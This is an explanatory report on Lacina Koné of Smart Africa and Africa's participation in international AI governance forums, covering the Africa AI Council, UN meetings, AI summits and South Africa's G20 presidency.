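# Lacina Koné on Africa's place in global AI governance forums

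## Who Lacina Koné is and where AI rules are discussed

Lacina Koné is an Ivorian engineer and official who has led Smart Africa, an intergovernmental alliance that coordinates digital policy among about 40 African states, since March 2019. In that post, Koné has argued at UN meetings and government summits that African countries should help write the international rules for artificial intelligence as well as adopt them. "Rules" here includes laws, technical standards and voluntary declarations, which make up most of what governments produce when they meet to discuss AI. Africa's influence depends on which kind of text is under discussion and who has the right to work on it.

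JICA's *Lacina Koné*, a curriculum vitae on the site of Japan's development agency, says that before taking the job Koné advised the president of Côte d'Ivoire on digital transformation and public reforms from 2011 to 2019, and earlier worked at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and the satellite operator Intelsat. Koné studied electronic engineering in the United Arab Emirates and then at Brunel University in Britain, and earned an MBA at George Washington University. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reported that Koné's last job before the appointment was instead director general of Qualicom, an IT firm working in Mali and Côte d'Ivoire. Koné may have held both posts at once.

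### An alliance beside the African Union

Smart Africa began at a 2013 summit in Kigali. Rwanda, Kenya, Uganda, South Sudan, Mali, Gabon and Burkina Faso adopted a manifesto there, according to *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025). Koné says in *Data is the new oil* (African Business) that the signatories promised to put information technology at the heart of development, build high-bandwidth networks, make administration more transparent and favour African companies and start-ups. All the heads of government of the African Union (AU), the organisation of all African states, endorsed the manifesto in 2014, according to *Smart Africa*, a page from Germany's development ministry (BMZ). The alliance now aims to create a single African digital market by 2030.

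Smart Africa had 24 member states when Koné took over in 2019, according to The New Times, and the best current figure is 42, which leaves 13 of the AU's 55 members outside. GIZ, Germany's development agency, gave 40 as of April 2025 in its fact sheet *Smart Africa* (2025), while African Business gave 41 in an interview with Koné ahead of a Kigali summit that month. Koné was using 42 by November 2025, in Africa News Agency's *African artificial intelligence must be inclusive and rooted in our realities*, and GIZ used the same number in July 2026 in *Accelerating Africa's digital economy*. Graphic Online's *Smart Africa Chief Lacina Koné to headline Pan African AI summit* still gave the older figure of 40 in July 2026.

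Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, chairs the board. The other members are the member countries' heads of state, the AU's commissioner for energy and infrastructure, the secretary-general of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, a UN agency), and representatives of companies and development partners, according to the press release *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (allAfrica, 2025). A steering committee makes decisions below board level. The ITU's head and the AU commissioner co-chaired its April 2025 meeting, which ministers, donors and company executives attended, according to Efficacy News' *Smart Africa Steering Committee Endorses Creation of Africa AI Council in Kigali*.

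Companies also pay for a good part of Smart Africa's budget. Koné's predecessor, Hamadoun Touré, explained the budget around the time of the handover in The New Times' *How Smart Africa secured operational budget*. States paid at least $50,000 a year. Companies paid $200,000 for platinum membership, $100,000 for gold and $50,000 for silver, while start-ups paid $5,000. Touré expected up to $4.5 million a year in total. The minimum fee from 24 states comes to only $1.2 million, so unless some governments paid well above the minimum, the 41 corporate members provided most of the budget. Corporate partners could also gain access to heads of state. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei joined a board meeting during the AU's 27th summit and shared its views with them, MyJoyOnline reported.

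Those numbers are seven years old. Koné told Africa News Agency in November 2025 that the alliance's funds had "more than tripled", without giving a sum. Among the alliance's donors, Germany is financing organisational support for the secretariat until May 2027, and the World Bank granted $20 million to Smart Africa's training academy, according to GIZ.

The African Union differs from all this in membership and authority. Every African state belongs to it, and only states do. It takes political positions on the continent's behalf, and since 2023 it has been a full member of the G20, the group of large economies. In July 2024 it adopted the main continental policy on AI, the *Continental AI Strategy*. The strategy sets out what Africa would need to benefit from AI: reliable electricity, broadband, data centres, computing power, large sets of good data, skills, research and a start-up sector.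 It also calls for regional coordination and international partnerships. National governments are responsible for carrying it out.

Smart Africa works at a lower level, on blueprints, pilot projects and harmonisation, which means making national laws and strategies compatible but not identical. At the 2025 Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual open meeting on internet policy, Koné said that Smart Africa's work on AI had to align with the AU text, according to the transcript of the IGF's *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025).

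The division of labour is less clear in practice. At another session of the same forum, Lesotho's technology minister, Nthati Moorosi, recalled asking someone from Smart Africa whether the various organisations ever met to see where they overlapped. The person conceded "some duplication to some extent", according to the transcript from Digital Watch's *Open Forum #5 Bridging digital divide for Inclusive Growth Under the GDC* (2025).

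### The Africa AI Council

Koné works on AI policy mainly through the Africa AI Council, which took most of a year to set up. Smart Africa announced the Council in Rabat on 4 February 2025. *Smart Africa Forms AI Council to Shape Africa's AI Future* (Benamara, 2025) reported that the alliance would unveil 15 members at the Kigali summit in April. The steering committee approved the Council in Kigali on 3 April, according to *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council* (Njoya, 2025), but no members were announced. CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council* reported that the committee told the secretariat to consult member states first and return with a plan for running the Council. A public call for nominations, with a deadline of 12 September, then drew more than 400 applications, and the board named the 15 members in November.

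When Koné described the Council in July 2025 at AI for Good, the ITU's yearly AI summit in Geneva, the Council had no members yet. He said it would have eight members from the private sector and seven from government because "it has to be private sector driven", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *What policy levers can bridge the AI divide?* (2025).

The November list kept the split of seven government seats and eight others. The government seats went to the ministers responsible for digital affairs in Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. Neither Egypt nor South Africa, the only African country with its own place in the G20, has a minister on the list. Smart Africa calls the other eight "independent members", a more accurate label than "private sector". Five come from companies: Google, Microsoft, the telecoms operator Orange, the AI firm InstaDeep and the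 Tunisian outlet Tunisie Haut Débit. The other three are the Gates Foundation's Africa director, the head of a hub for African-language technology, and a data science professor at the University of Pretoria who also co-founded an AI company.

Five of the 15 members work for foreign-owned companies or a foreign foundation. Four are from Google, Microsoft, Orange and the Gates Foundation, and the fifth heads InstaDeep, which began in Tunisia but has belonged to the German company BioNTech since 2023. Benamara reported that the Gates Foundation also supplied start-up funding for the Council's strategic plan through the Kenyan technology firm Qhala. These ties fit awkwardly with the announcement's talk of digital sovereignty. Koné's answer, given at the IGF session, is that the leading models all come from private firms, in America, France and China alike, so African governments need private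 money and should create the conditions for it. This is a reasonable argument for involving companies, but a weaker one for putting the largest foreign suppliers on a body that recommends policy on governance and markets.

On the Council's work, Koné gave the IGF audience five headings:

- compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models
- datasets
- algorithms, where the worry is cultural bias
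- governance
- the market

The official lists of themes differ slightly from Koné's. The April communiqué listed skills instead of algorithms. By November there were six themes, which included talent and investment but not algorithms. The change shifts the Council's focus towards building an industry, in line with what Wiaterek and colleagues predicted in May 2025, when they expected it to avoid positions heavy on regulation.

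Koné gave the most ambitious version of the Council's purpose on the day of the announcement. "Our Board mandated us to ensure that Africa leads — not follows," Koné said in the release, adding that the continent should create AI technologies as well as consume them. The mandate printed beside the quotation is only to provide "strategic, actionable recommendations". The call for nominations, as iAfrica published it, said the Council would be an "advisory body" and would strengthen Africa's influence over global AI standards, but it did not name any forum in which the Council would do so. TechAfrica News (2026) likewise described the Council, under the steering committee's leadership, as critical to shaping Africa's position in the world.

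None of this gives the Council a part in international negotiations. It advises African governments, and no published mandate lets it negotiate, vote or sign on anyone's behalf. Wiaterek and colleagues proposed that the Council convene a working group on AI safety and security that could represent it at international forums, which suggests that the Council did not already have a role in them.

The Africa AI Council's record so far also suggests a focus on delivery within Africa. Its members first met in person in March 2026, on the sidelines of a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) lists coordinated policy approaches, training and partnerships as the outcomes, but no common position on any international text. Smart Africa's newest venture, the AI Leaders Collective, has a similar focus.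 Smart Africa launched it with the Digital Impact Alliance on 1 December 2026 to turn Africa's AI priorities into results, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026).

### The forums and what they can decide

None of the forums where Koné has made this case can impose AI rules on a country. Binding AI law comes mainly from national legislatures and the European Union, whose AI Act applies to companies that sell into Europe. The international meetings produce non-binding outcomes, and they differ considerably in who can attend.

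| Forum | Who may take part | Does the output bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly, which adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 | All member states, one vote each | No. The Compact is a political commitment |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in Geneva in July 2026 | All UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | No |
| Internet Governance Forum | Anyone who registers | No. It takes no decisions |
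| AI for Good | Anyone who registers; the ITU picks the speakers | No |
| AI summits (Bletchley 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026) | Governments, companies and others whom the host invites | No. Each government chooses whether to sign |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the AU, plus the host's guests | No legal force, but members must agree on the wording |
| Technical committees of ISO, the international standards body | National standards bodies, which vote | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires the standard |

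The Stimson Center (2026), a Washington think tank, traces the common history of the UN entries from a 2019 UN panel on digital cooperation, through the secretary-general's report *Our Common Agenda*, to the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement on digital cooperation. The idea that AI needs global governance became explicit along the way. The Global Dialogue has modest aims. According to the United Nations transcript, the speaker who opened one of its thematic sessions in July 2026 talked of following developments closely, identifying what works and helping to "codify and disseminate good practices".

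The IGF is looser still. IISD, a policy institute, reported that UN agencies, companies, engineers and civil society groups took part in 2025. *IGF 2025 Global AI Governance* (Nisar, Zunair and colleagues, 2025) reports that the IGF's own network on AI spent a session that June working out how the forum could have more impact on AI governance.

### Three meanings of a seat at the table

African leaders and their partners often say that the continent needs "a seat at the table". The phrase can mean attending, speaking for a bloc, voting, or helping to write the text, and an organisation can do one of these without the others.

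Being present is the easiest to get. Koné sat on a half-hour panel at AI for Good in July 2025 with officials from Zimbabwe, Costa Rica, Lithuania and the Philippines, and nobody in the room had to act on what the panel said. Presence still has some value. Wiaterek and colleagues make the best argument for it, which is that countries that attend meetings on AI safety hear about risks that others would not volunteer to them. They overstate "Africa's exclusion" from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI models. Kenya was a founding member in 2024, although it represented only itself.

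An organisation needs a mandate from its members to speak for them. The AU has one in the G20, but Smart Africa's is less clear. Its heads of state told the secretariat to make sure that Africa leads on AI, which sets a goal but does not authorise Koné to commit 42 governments to specific wording. Others are also working on an African position. The UN Economic Commission for Africa held a meeting in 2026 that helped shape the continent's "collective voice" on AI governance, according to ECA's *Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa* (2026). The Africa Public Interest AI Council, which is separate from Smart Africa's council, will advise governments on technology rules, Njaaga reported in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*

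A vote or a role in drafting the text is the strongest of the three, and African states already have more of this influence than claims of their exclusion imply. They make up more than a quarter of the UN's members. Zambia and Sweden led the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. G20 members settle declarations by consensus, so the AU can refuse wording it opposes. A quarter of the countries engaged in ISO's work on AI standards are now African, according to African Business' *Africa stakes its claim in global AI governance*, although joining a committee doesn't give a country the engineers it needs to help draft standards.

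Smart Africa has no vote in the General Assembly and no G20 seat of its own. Any influence it has on an international text has to come through the ministers of governments that vote. It has regular access to these ministers, and seven of them sit on its AI Council.

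## What Koné told United Nations meetings

Koné argued for an African say in AI at three UN meetings in the summer of 2025. He spoke at the Internet Governance Forum in Norway on 24 and 26 June, and at AI for Good in Geneva on 10 July. The speeches overlap a good deal, so this section treats them as one argument. It starts with language, moves on to data and scale, and ends with a claim about what sort of AI Africa needs.

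The first session was about the Global Digital Compact, whose five objectives cover connectivity, the digital economy, online safety, data and AI. On AI, the Compact committed governments to set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue. The African Union (AU) tried to influence the text during the negotiations. In the AU's *African Digital Compact*, the head of its Commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, urged African countries to coordinate their positions and "speak with a unified voice", and an appendix offered guidance to their negotiators. That document is dated July 2024, only two months before the UN adopted the Global Digital Compact, and it includes a comparison with a UN draft. When Koné discussed the Global Digital Compact in June 2025, the question was how African countries would carry it out.

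### Two thousand languages

Koné pointed out at all three meetings that Africa has more than 2,000 languages. People who speak none of the big international languages struggle to use most digital services. He called AI an "equalizer" because it could let them use technology in their own language, even if they had never been to school. He warned on 26 June that outsiders might train the models and pass on their own cultural biases, according to the Internet Governance Forum's captions. In Geneva he said that Africans would be "riding in someone else's future" unless they trained models in their own languages, according to the Digital Watch transcript.

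This is a good argument for African involvement in building models. Whoever picks the training data and checks the answers strongly influences what a model gets wrong. But training a model in Africa doesn't remove bias. Developers will probably start with languages that have many speakers and plenty of written material, such as Swahili. Someone who speaks a small language may find a team in Nairobi almost as remote as one in California.

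Koné was also too optimistic about data. He called Africa "the number one frontier" for data to train AI, and in Geneva he offered its 1.4 billion people as a dataset. But what people say or write has to be recorded, labelled and checked before it becomes a dataset. At the 24 June session Maha Abdel Nasser, an Egyptian member of parliament, also claimed that Africa had the world's largest datasets, but added that African countries lacked the data flows and regulation to make those datasets usable for AI.

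Koné also told the Geneva audience that only 15 to 20 per cent of Africans lack mobile coverage, while many more have coverage but don't go online. He blamed the cost of data, the price of smartphones, a lack of local content and poor online security. Just 36 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, as Munga notes in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (2026). Better language models would help mainly with local content. They would do little for the family in Koné's example, who must choose between a phone and the rent.

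### Foreign models and African data

On 26 June Koné said that more than 1,000 African start-ups were downloading models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek every day and training them on servers outside the continent. He gave no source for the number. He added that once you have trained such a system, "you can never get the information back again".

This conflates several things. A start-up that builds on a foreign model usually sends it requests through an interface, often with some customer data attached, and gets back answers. This doesn't itself train the model. The provider may keep a copy of a request, and its terms determine whether it can later train on that copy. Those terms differ between companies and between free and business accounts. OpenAI stopped training on data from its developer interface by default in 2023.

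Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a company's own examples, is closer to what Koné described. A start-up that fine-tunes a model on OpenAI's servers has to leave the adjusted model there. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so a start-up can download them, fine-tune them and run them in Kigali or Lagos without sending any data to China.

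Koné is right in the narrow sense that nobody can reliably remove everything a model has learned from some data, except by retraining it without that data. But the start-up still has its original records, and ordinary use of a model doesn't mean the start-up has trained one. Dependence is the bigger problem, since a foreign provider can raise its prices or withdraw a model that an African business relies on. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, expressed the worry more carefully in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warned of "entrenching dependence on external AI solutions", including systems trained on those countries' own data.

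Koné proposed a remedy in an April 2025 interview with African Business: "African data must stay in Africa". He noted that the continent has only 152 of the world's 8,000 data centres. That is 1.9 per cent of the centres for nearly a fifth of the world's people. Munga puts Africa's share of capacity at under 1 per cent and adds that only 5 per cent of the continent's AI talent can get the compute they need.

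Africa has so little capacity that a strict rule would cut many start-ups off from the services they use before they had replacements. Keeping data in Africa also doesn't guarantee control over it. If an American company runs a data centre in Nairobi, US authorities may still be able to order the company to hand over the data stored there. The slogan works better as a case for investment than as a law. Unlike national rules that keep data inside each country, though, a rule based on it would let data move between African states, as Koné's single digital market would require.

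### Scale and usefulness

"No country in Africa can actually succeed in AI alone," Koné said on 24 June, according to Digital Watch's *Bridging digital divide for Inclusive Growth Under the GDC* (2025). He argued that size explains the difference between the United States and China, and that size and integration explain the difference between India and Africa. India has about as many people as Africa but has one national government and one market, so integration must explain the second difference. Koné said that African countries that develop AI separately will end up as latecomers (the transcript has "late commerce").

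How far this is true depends on what they are building. Large data centres are expensive, so it makes sense for small countries to share them. A model for one language can be a much smaller project. Koné seems to accept this, since he told the Geneva panel he was a "true believer in a decentralized AI" and predicted that Africa would surprise people with its local language models within a year. Countries could share computing power and still build many separate models.

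Koné's other main point was that Africa wants the AI that is most useful for farming, health care and education, and does not need the most powerful AI. He told the forum on 26 June that Africa's population has grown by about a billion since 1980 and that the number of schools, hospitals and banks has not kept up. AI could serve some of the people these institutions do not reach.

Two days earlier, according to the Digital Watch transcript, Koné said Africa should be talking about its own "frontier model", the industry's term for the most capable systems, with African companies in the lead. The Internet Governance Forum's captions have "future model" instead, but "frontier" is more likely because he had just been talking about the leading American, European and Chinese models. If he meant it literally, Africa would be joining the race for power after all, but he may simply have meant a home-grown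 model.

A harder problem with usefulness as a test is that an African ministry using it alone might well buy a foreign model. Koné's thousand start-ups presumably chose OpenAI and DeepSeek because they found those models useful, and a more capable model will often give better advice on crops or symptoms too. The case for African models has to rest on languages that foreign companies neglect, on cost, or on control.

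### Aligning with other people's rules

On rules for AI, Koné talked mostly about fitting in with what already existed. He told the forum that 18 or 19 African countries had national AI strategies. On 26 June, he said Smart Africa's role was to align them with the work of the UN's "high level" body, while looking at Europe's safeguards and staying in line with the AU strategy.

He almost certainly meant the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which the UN secretary-general convened in 2023. Its final report found that international cooperation on AI had left out countries of the Global South, according to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026). The report also recommended the scientific panel and the regular policy dialogue. So Koné wanted Africa to help write the rules, but described Smart Africa's job as checking African strategies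 against texts written mostly outside Africa.

Koné probably wanted compatible policies and saw them as a first step towards influence. No country would have to adopt a standard text, but "All sizes should fit together," he said. Smart Africa had compared the national strategies with one another and with the UN and AU texts, and about 90 per cent of the strategies already dealt with ethics, inclusion and sustainability. It planned to take the results to a meeting of ICT ministers that July, and then to regulators.

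Compatible laws would make it easier for companies to work across borders and could help governments bargain together. Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, argues that without a common architecture built on the AU strategy, African states will keep negotiating one by one with more powerful blocs. It wants that architecture to be binding, which goes further than Koné did. The UN's rules can also fairly be called partly Africa's own, because African governments helped to adopt the Compact but had no such part in the EU's AI Act.

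Koné explained how UN texts would reach African ministers, but not how a shared African position would reach the UN. In a video message to the same forum, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that negotiations on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue were still under way, IISD reported. But Koné did not say in either session what he wanted from the negotiations.

Two countries can agree on the principles of ethics, inclusion and sustainability and still disagree about police use of facial recognition, or about who pays when an AI system causes harm. Koné also judged a national strategy by whether it was "conducive for private sector investment", and on 24 June he said that AI governance should provide safeguards without "rigid regulation". Those preferences would tend to produce lighter rules.

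On 24 June, an audience member asked why African countries were each writing their own strategy instead of adapting the AU's. The questioner said that fewer than 25 countries had signed the Malabo Convention, the AU's treaty on cybersecurity and data protection. Koné replied that policies should fit together and that Africans had to cooperate. He did not address the questioner's point that African governments agree on texts and then fail to sign up to them, and Smart Africa cannot make them sign.

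### Surveillance, distant meetings and duplication

Neema Iyer, founder of the Ugandan civil society organisation Pollicy, shared the 26 June panel with Koné and raised different concerns. Before he spoke, she said that AI was already undermining governance in Africa, through automated disinformation and through surveillance tools that "stifle voices at scale". Later she urged civil society to resist the "quiet import" of such tools and to take part in decisions about what governments buy. She also wanted compulsory public interest assessments before anyone deployed an AI system.

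Koné agreed with the speakers before him and said the situation was worse than they had described. He then moved on to languages, compute and the market. He later mentioned human and digital rights, but did not discuss surveillance by African governments. That leaves a gap in his case, because some of the governments that would write Africa's rules may also buy surveillance tools, and keeping data in Africa would not protect a journalist from her own government. Research ICT Africa describes a "documented pattern" of states acting as both regulators and users of AI, and wants independent bodies to oversee them.

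Iyer also questioned the setting, saying the panel was in Norway having a "conversation that doesn't apply to most people living on the continent". She still thought it extremely important for Africans to attend such meetings, as long as this did not come at the expense of local communities. She asked where the women's organisations, trade unions and journalists were. Her question applies to Koné as much as to the UN, because his model of participation is mostly governments and companies.

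Nthati Moorosi, the Lesotho minister who had asked Smart Africa about duplication, raised the subject before Koné spoke on 24 June. She wanted the UN to bring the organisations together, cut overlapping programmes and spend the savings on connectivity. She also wanted countries to set targets and report back to explain any they missed. Wisdom Donko, an audience member from Ghana, then complained that Smart Africa seemed to be duplicating the work of the existing internet community, and asked it to coordinate that work instead. The session ended with four proposals for new joint projects. When a panellist tried to add another, the moderator, Mactar Seck of the UN Economic Commission for Africa, stopped him, saying "we have enough projects".

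### The Global Dialogue of July 2026

None of these 2025 meetings produced a text negotiated by governments. After the AI governance day in Geneva where Koné spoke, its Emirati and French co-chairs, Al Mesmar and Bouverot, published a summary, the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025). The Global Dialogue has a firmer basis, because the UN General Assembly created it by resolution in August 2025. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs (United Nations, 2026). The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reported in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) that more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants took part.

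The resolution asks the Dialogue to discuss international cooperation, share good practice and help developing countries gain skills and high-performance computing. The Dialogue cannot bind anyone, so SABC News' opinion piece *UN Global Dialogue on AI will write the rules* (2026) goes too far in calling it a "seat at the rule-making table". Research ICT Africa expects non-binding norms and, with luck, some UN resolutions. Such norms could still matter because governments sometimes turn them into law later. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, according to the ITU (2026).

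Koné does not appear to have made a public statement at the Dialogue or at AI for Good that week.

African states spoke collectively there through the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that includes almost all of them. Uruguay spoke on behalf of the group and China. The best guide to the view of an African head of state is Kagame's speech at AI for Good that week, which largely matches Koné's own views. Kagame asked for more accessible computing power, connectivity and energy, better skills, and governance that builds trust. He said that Africans were no longer satisfied to be "passive consumers" of technology.

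Civil society groups asked for more specific things. CIPESA (2026), a digital rights organisation covering East and Southern Africa, published a joint statement by two coalitions ahead of the meeting. They wanted:

- a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI that seriously endangers human rights, such as spyware and remote biometric recognition
- a binding UN treaty on transnational companies, adapted to cover abuses in AI supply chains
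- a publicly funded computing network, a "CERN for AI", open to researchers from developing countries
- data rules that let communities decide how others reuse their data

The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* also asked for a fund for compute in the Global South, and for red lines on AI, ideally in a global convention. The Dialogue can't grant any of this by itself, because a fund needs donors and a moratorium needs governments that will enforce it. But the requests are specific enough for a government to accept or refuse, and Koné offered nothing that specific in 2025. The moratorium would also address part of Iyer's complaint about surveillance. Research ICT Africa had a similar aim in *AI Futures* (2026), a collection meant to help shape the agenda in Geneva rather than just respond to other people's.

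Smart Africa may get more influence from the AI for Good Global Commission, which started work the same week. The ITU convened the commission, which first met on 8 July with Kagame and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, as co-chairs, according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026). The commission says its purpose is to find "practical pathways" to trusted AI. Its 40 members include the AU's infrastructure commissioner, the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, and the African telecoms company MTN, Munga reports.

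Many of these people already work with Koné, either on Smart Africa's board (Kagame, the AU commissioner and the head of the ITU) or on the Africa AI Council (the Nigerian and Togolese ministers). These ties give Smart Africa much better access to the advisory group than a half-hour panel does, but governments don't negotiate UN texts in that group.

Munga also worries about overlap, much as Moorosi did a year earlier. The Commission, the Dialogue, the scientific panel and the UN's older forum on the information society all met in Geneva that July with similar agendas. The Commission builds on the UN's Broadband Commission, whose advice on connectivity Koné had cited in Geneva in 2025. The Broadband Commission made more than 70 recommendations over 15 years and still missed its target of getting everyone online. Munga thinks the new commission could do better by turning the panel's findings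 into practical steps and raising money through its corporate members. African governments have already proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which had yet to take off when she wrote in late July.

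## The AI summits and South Africa's G20 presidency

The host government of an AI summit chooses the guests and largely sets the agenda, unlike at UN meetings. Since 2023 the agenda has shifted from the dangers of the most powerful models towards development, which Koné prefers. The G20 shifted similarly under South Africa in 2025, but the United States took over the presidency that December and reversed the change.

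### From catastrophic risk to development

Britain hosted the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through misuse or loss of control. In Seoul six months later, leading AI companies promised to publish their plans for managing such risks. France then held an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit". By the New Delhi summit, one working group out of seven dealt with safety, according to *Building Bridges through AI* (2026), the programme of a preparatory event run by AFD, France's development agency. The other groups covered subjects such as skills, science, inclusion and economic growth.

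The harms Koné names are bias, the neglect of African languages and dependence on foreign suppliers, which need different remedies from catastrophic risks. Preventing a catastrophe requires someone to test the most powerful models before release and be able to stop them. Most of the companies that make these models are American or Chinese, so an African government can do little about that directly. It can do more about bias and dependence, for instance by paying for datasets, testing products in local languages and buying from more than one supplier. It makes sense for Koné, as head of Smart Africa, to concentrate on problems that its members can act on.

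Still, a large cyberattack or an engineered disease would also harm countries that build no AI, so African states have their own reasons to want a say in how developers test their models. The two agendas also overlap, because a model's safeguards may work less well in Hausa or Zulu than in English if its developers trained and tested it less in those languages.

Koné's remarks at the UN meetings and in New Delhi did not address catastrophic risk or loss of control, so they don't show whether he shares or dismisses those concerns.

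### Side meetings in Paris

*The Forum's Guide to the AI Action Summit* (Paris Peace Forum, 2025) lists a closed meeting of Smart Africa's ministerial network, which the Forum was helping to organise, at the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. It was scheduled for 4.30 to 6 p.m. on the second day, a week after Smart Africa had announced its AI Council in Rabat. A closed meeting was a sensible way to work on a common position, because ministers can speak more frankly in private. But it came too late in the summit to have much effect on the declaration.

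There were several other Africa-related events on the sidelines of the summit. AFD and Togo's digital ministry had an event on AI for development that started at the same time as the meeting, in another part of the city. The Forum had scheduled a 45-minute closed discussion of AI in Africa for the previous morning and an invitation-only dinner on disinformation in Africa for that evening.

The Council of Europe's *2025 AI Action Summit* (2025) announced another side event that day, a workshop on African engagement in global AI governance. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, planned to hold it straight after a signing ceremony for its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention is one of the few international AI texts binding on countries that ratify them, and countries outside Europe can join. Eleven states from outside the Council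 helped to negotiate it, among them Argentina, Costa Rica and Japan, but none was African. An African country that wants to join now has to accept wording that others settled, which is Koné's complaint.

### Who went to New Delhi

The event in Paris on 28 January 2026 was meant to prepare the summit's working group on economic growth and social good. The programme listed Koné on the last panel, a half-hour discussion of international cooperation with officials from Senegal and the European Commission and the head of Orange's business in Africa and the Middle East. AFD's *Building bridges through AI*, a page published after the event, confirms that Koné attended and offers a replay. AFD's later article, *New Delhi summit calls for AI in the public interest*, quotes India's ambassador to France rather than Koné. The ambassador said the Global South must be "a co-creator of AI, not just a user".

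Koné also attended the summit, which India held from 16 to 20 February. His argument had changed little, judging by the quotations in Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (2026). He again argued for local languages and for pooling resources, so that African countries could "cooperate or collaborate on the foundations, and compete on performance". He added, with some justification, that everyone was now talking about sovereignty, which Smart Africa had been talking about for five years.

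The proposal for "data embassies" was more interesting. A government with a data embassy stores data in another country's data centre but keeps it under its own law. A small state could use one in a neighbouring country instead of building its own centre, so the idea is more practical than requiring data to stay at home. It depends on the host country honouring the arrangement, and an alliance of governments is a good place to negotiate that.

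In *India AI Impact Summit*, CIPESA's Lillian Nalwoga called the summit a missed opportunity for Africa. By her count, only two African leaders attended, from Mauritius and Seychelles, along with ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. She wrote that 92 countries attended and that only 11 African countries endorsed the final declaration. African start-ups showed their products, but civil society groups, academics and business leaders from the continent were "largely sidelined".

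Only eleven of the AU's 55 members, a fifth, endorsed the declaration. Nalwoga suggests two explanations: the organisers consulted Africans too little, or the agenda did not match their priorities. A simpler explanation seems to be that many countries did not attend. She names six African countries that sent a leader or a minister, and ITWeb Africa's *Global South wins hearts at India AI Impact Summit* mentions delegates from Ghana and Uganda. Those eight countries are fewer than the eleven that endorsed the text. Other countries may have sent officials whom neither account mentions, but these numbers don't suggest that many African governments came to New Delhi and refused to sign.

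### Would coordination have helped?

Koné proposes that African countries remedy their weak representation by acting together. By the time of the summit, Smart Africa had already been coordinating them for more than a decade, and the members of its AI Council had been in place for three months. Rwanda, Kenya and Togo, three of the four countries whose ministers Nalwoga lists, have seats on the Council. The Council's other four governments are not on her list, so membership evidently did not ensure that a country's minister went to New Delhi.

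Coordination could have made attendance matter less, though. If Smart Africa's 42 members had agreed on a position in advance, the few ministers present could have argued for it on behalf of the others, and absent governments could perhaps have endorsed the declaration from home. The 11 endorsements might then have risen to 30 or 40. But the members would have to give someone a mandate to speak for them, and Koné does not have one.

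More signatures would also not have changed the text. Governments and experts do much of the work on a summit's results in working groups in the months before it. As Nalwoga notes, Rwanda co-chaired the group on human capital, and that probably mattered more than a dozen late endorsements would have. Coordination would help most in these groups. For example, Rwanda's officials could have arrived with wording that other African governments had already approved.

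Nalwoga blames the poor turnout at such meetings partly on weak coordination, but also on a lack of money to attend regularly and on unfinished national policies. She wants common negotiating positions based on the AU's AI strategy, an approach close to Koné's. She also wants training for regulators and a bigger role for civil society. Koné's model offers less for civil society, because his Council has seats for Google and Microsoft but none for a rights group.

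Attending the New Delhi summit did not guarantee a chance to be heard either. An estimated 50,000 people crowded into the main venue, some speakers missed their own panels, and delegates told Devex that some of the best conversations took place at private dinners in nearby hotels. Still, *Africa bets big on responsible AI*, an item labelled "featured" in The New Times, shows Koné signing a memorandum of understanding with Wadhwani AI Global on the sidelines.

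The summit's declaration called for fairer access to AI resources, and 88 countries and international organisations had signed it at the time of Devex's report. The signatories did not agree on how to regulate AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He would co-host the G20's meeting on the subject that September.

### South Africa's AI task force

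South Africa was the first African country to chair the G20, and during its year as chair it set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. The country's deputy communications minister, Mondli Gungubele, called the task force the "nerve centre" for how every G20 working group, from health to tourism, dealt with AI.

Most of the results came from meetings in Cape Town at the end of September 2025. Digital economy ministers met on the 29th, and the next day the task force met and a two-day AI for Africa conference began. Much of the ministers' text, published as the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group* (2025), closely resembles Koné's speeches. It covers cooperation on computing facilities, representative datasets, algorithmic bias and models for local languages. But the ministers also reaffirmed the importance of "data free flow with trust", the principle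 that data should cross borders as long as privacy and security rules protect it. That is hard to reconcile with Koné's slogan that African data must stay in Africa.

Both meetings ended with a statement by the South African chair. The year before, in Brazil, the G20's digital ministers had adopted a joint declaration, which commits the other members to more than a chair's statement does.

The main outcome for the continent was the AI for Africa Initiative. The *Chair's Statement* (2025) from the G20 task force describes it as a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the AU, which the AU developed with South Africa's presidency. It is meant to help African countries with computing power, training, datasets and infrastructure.

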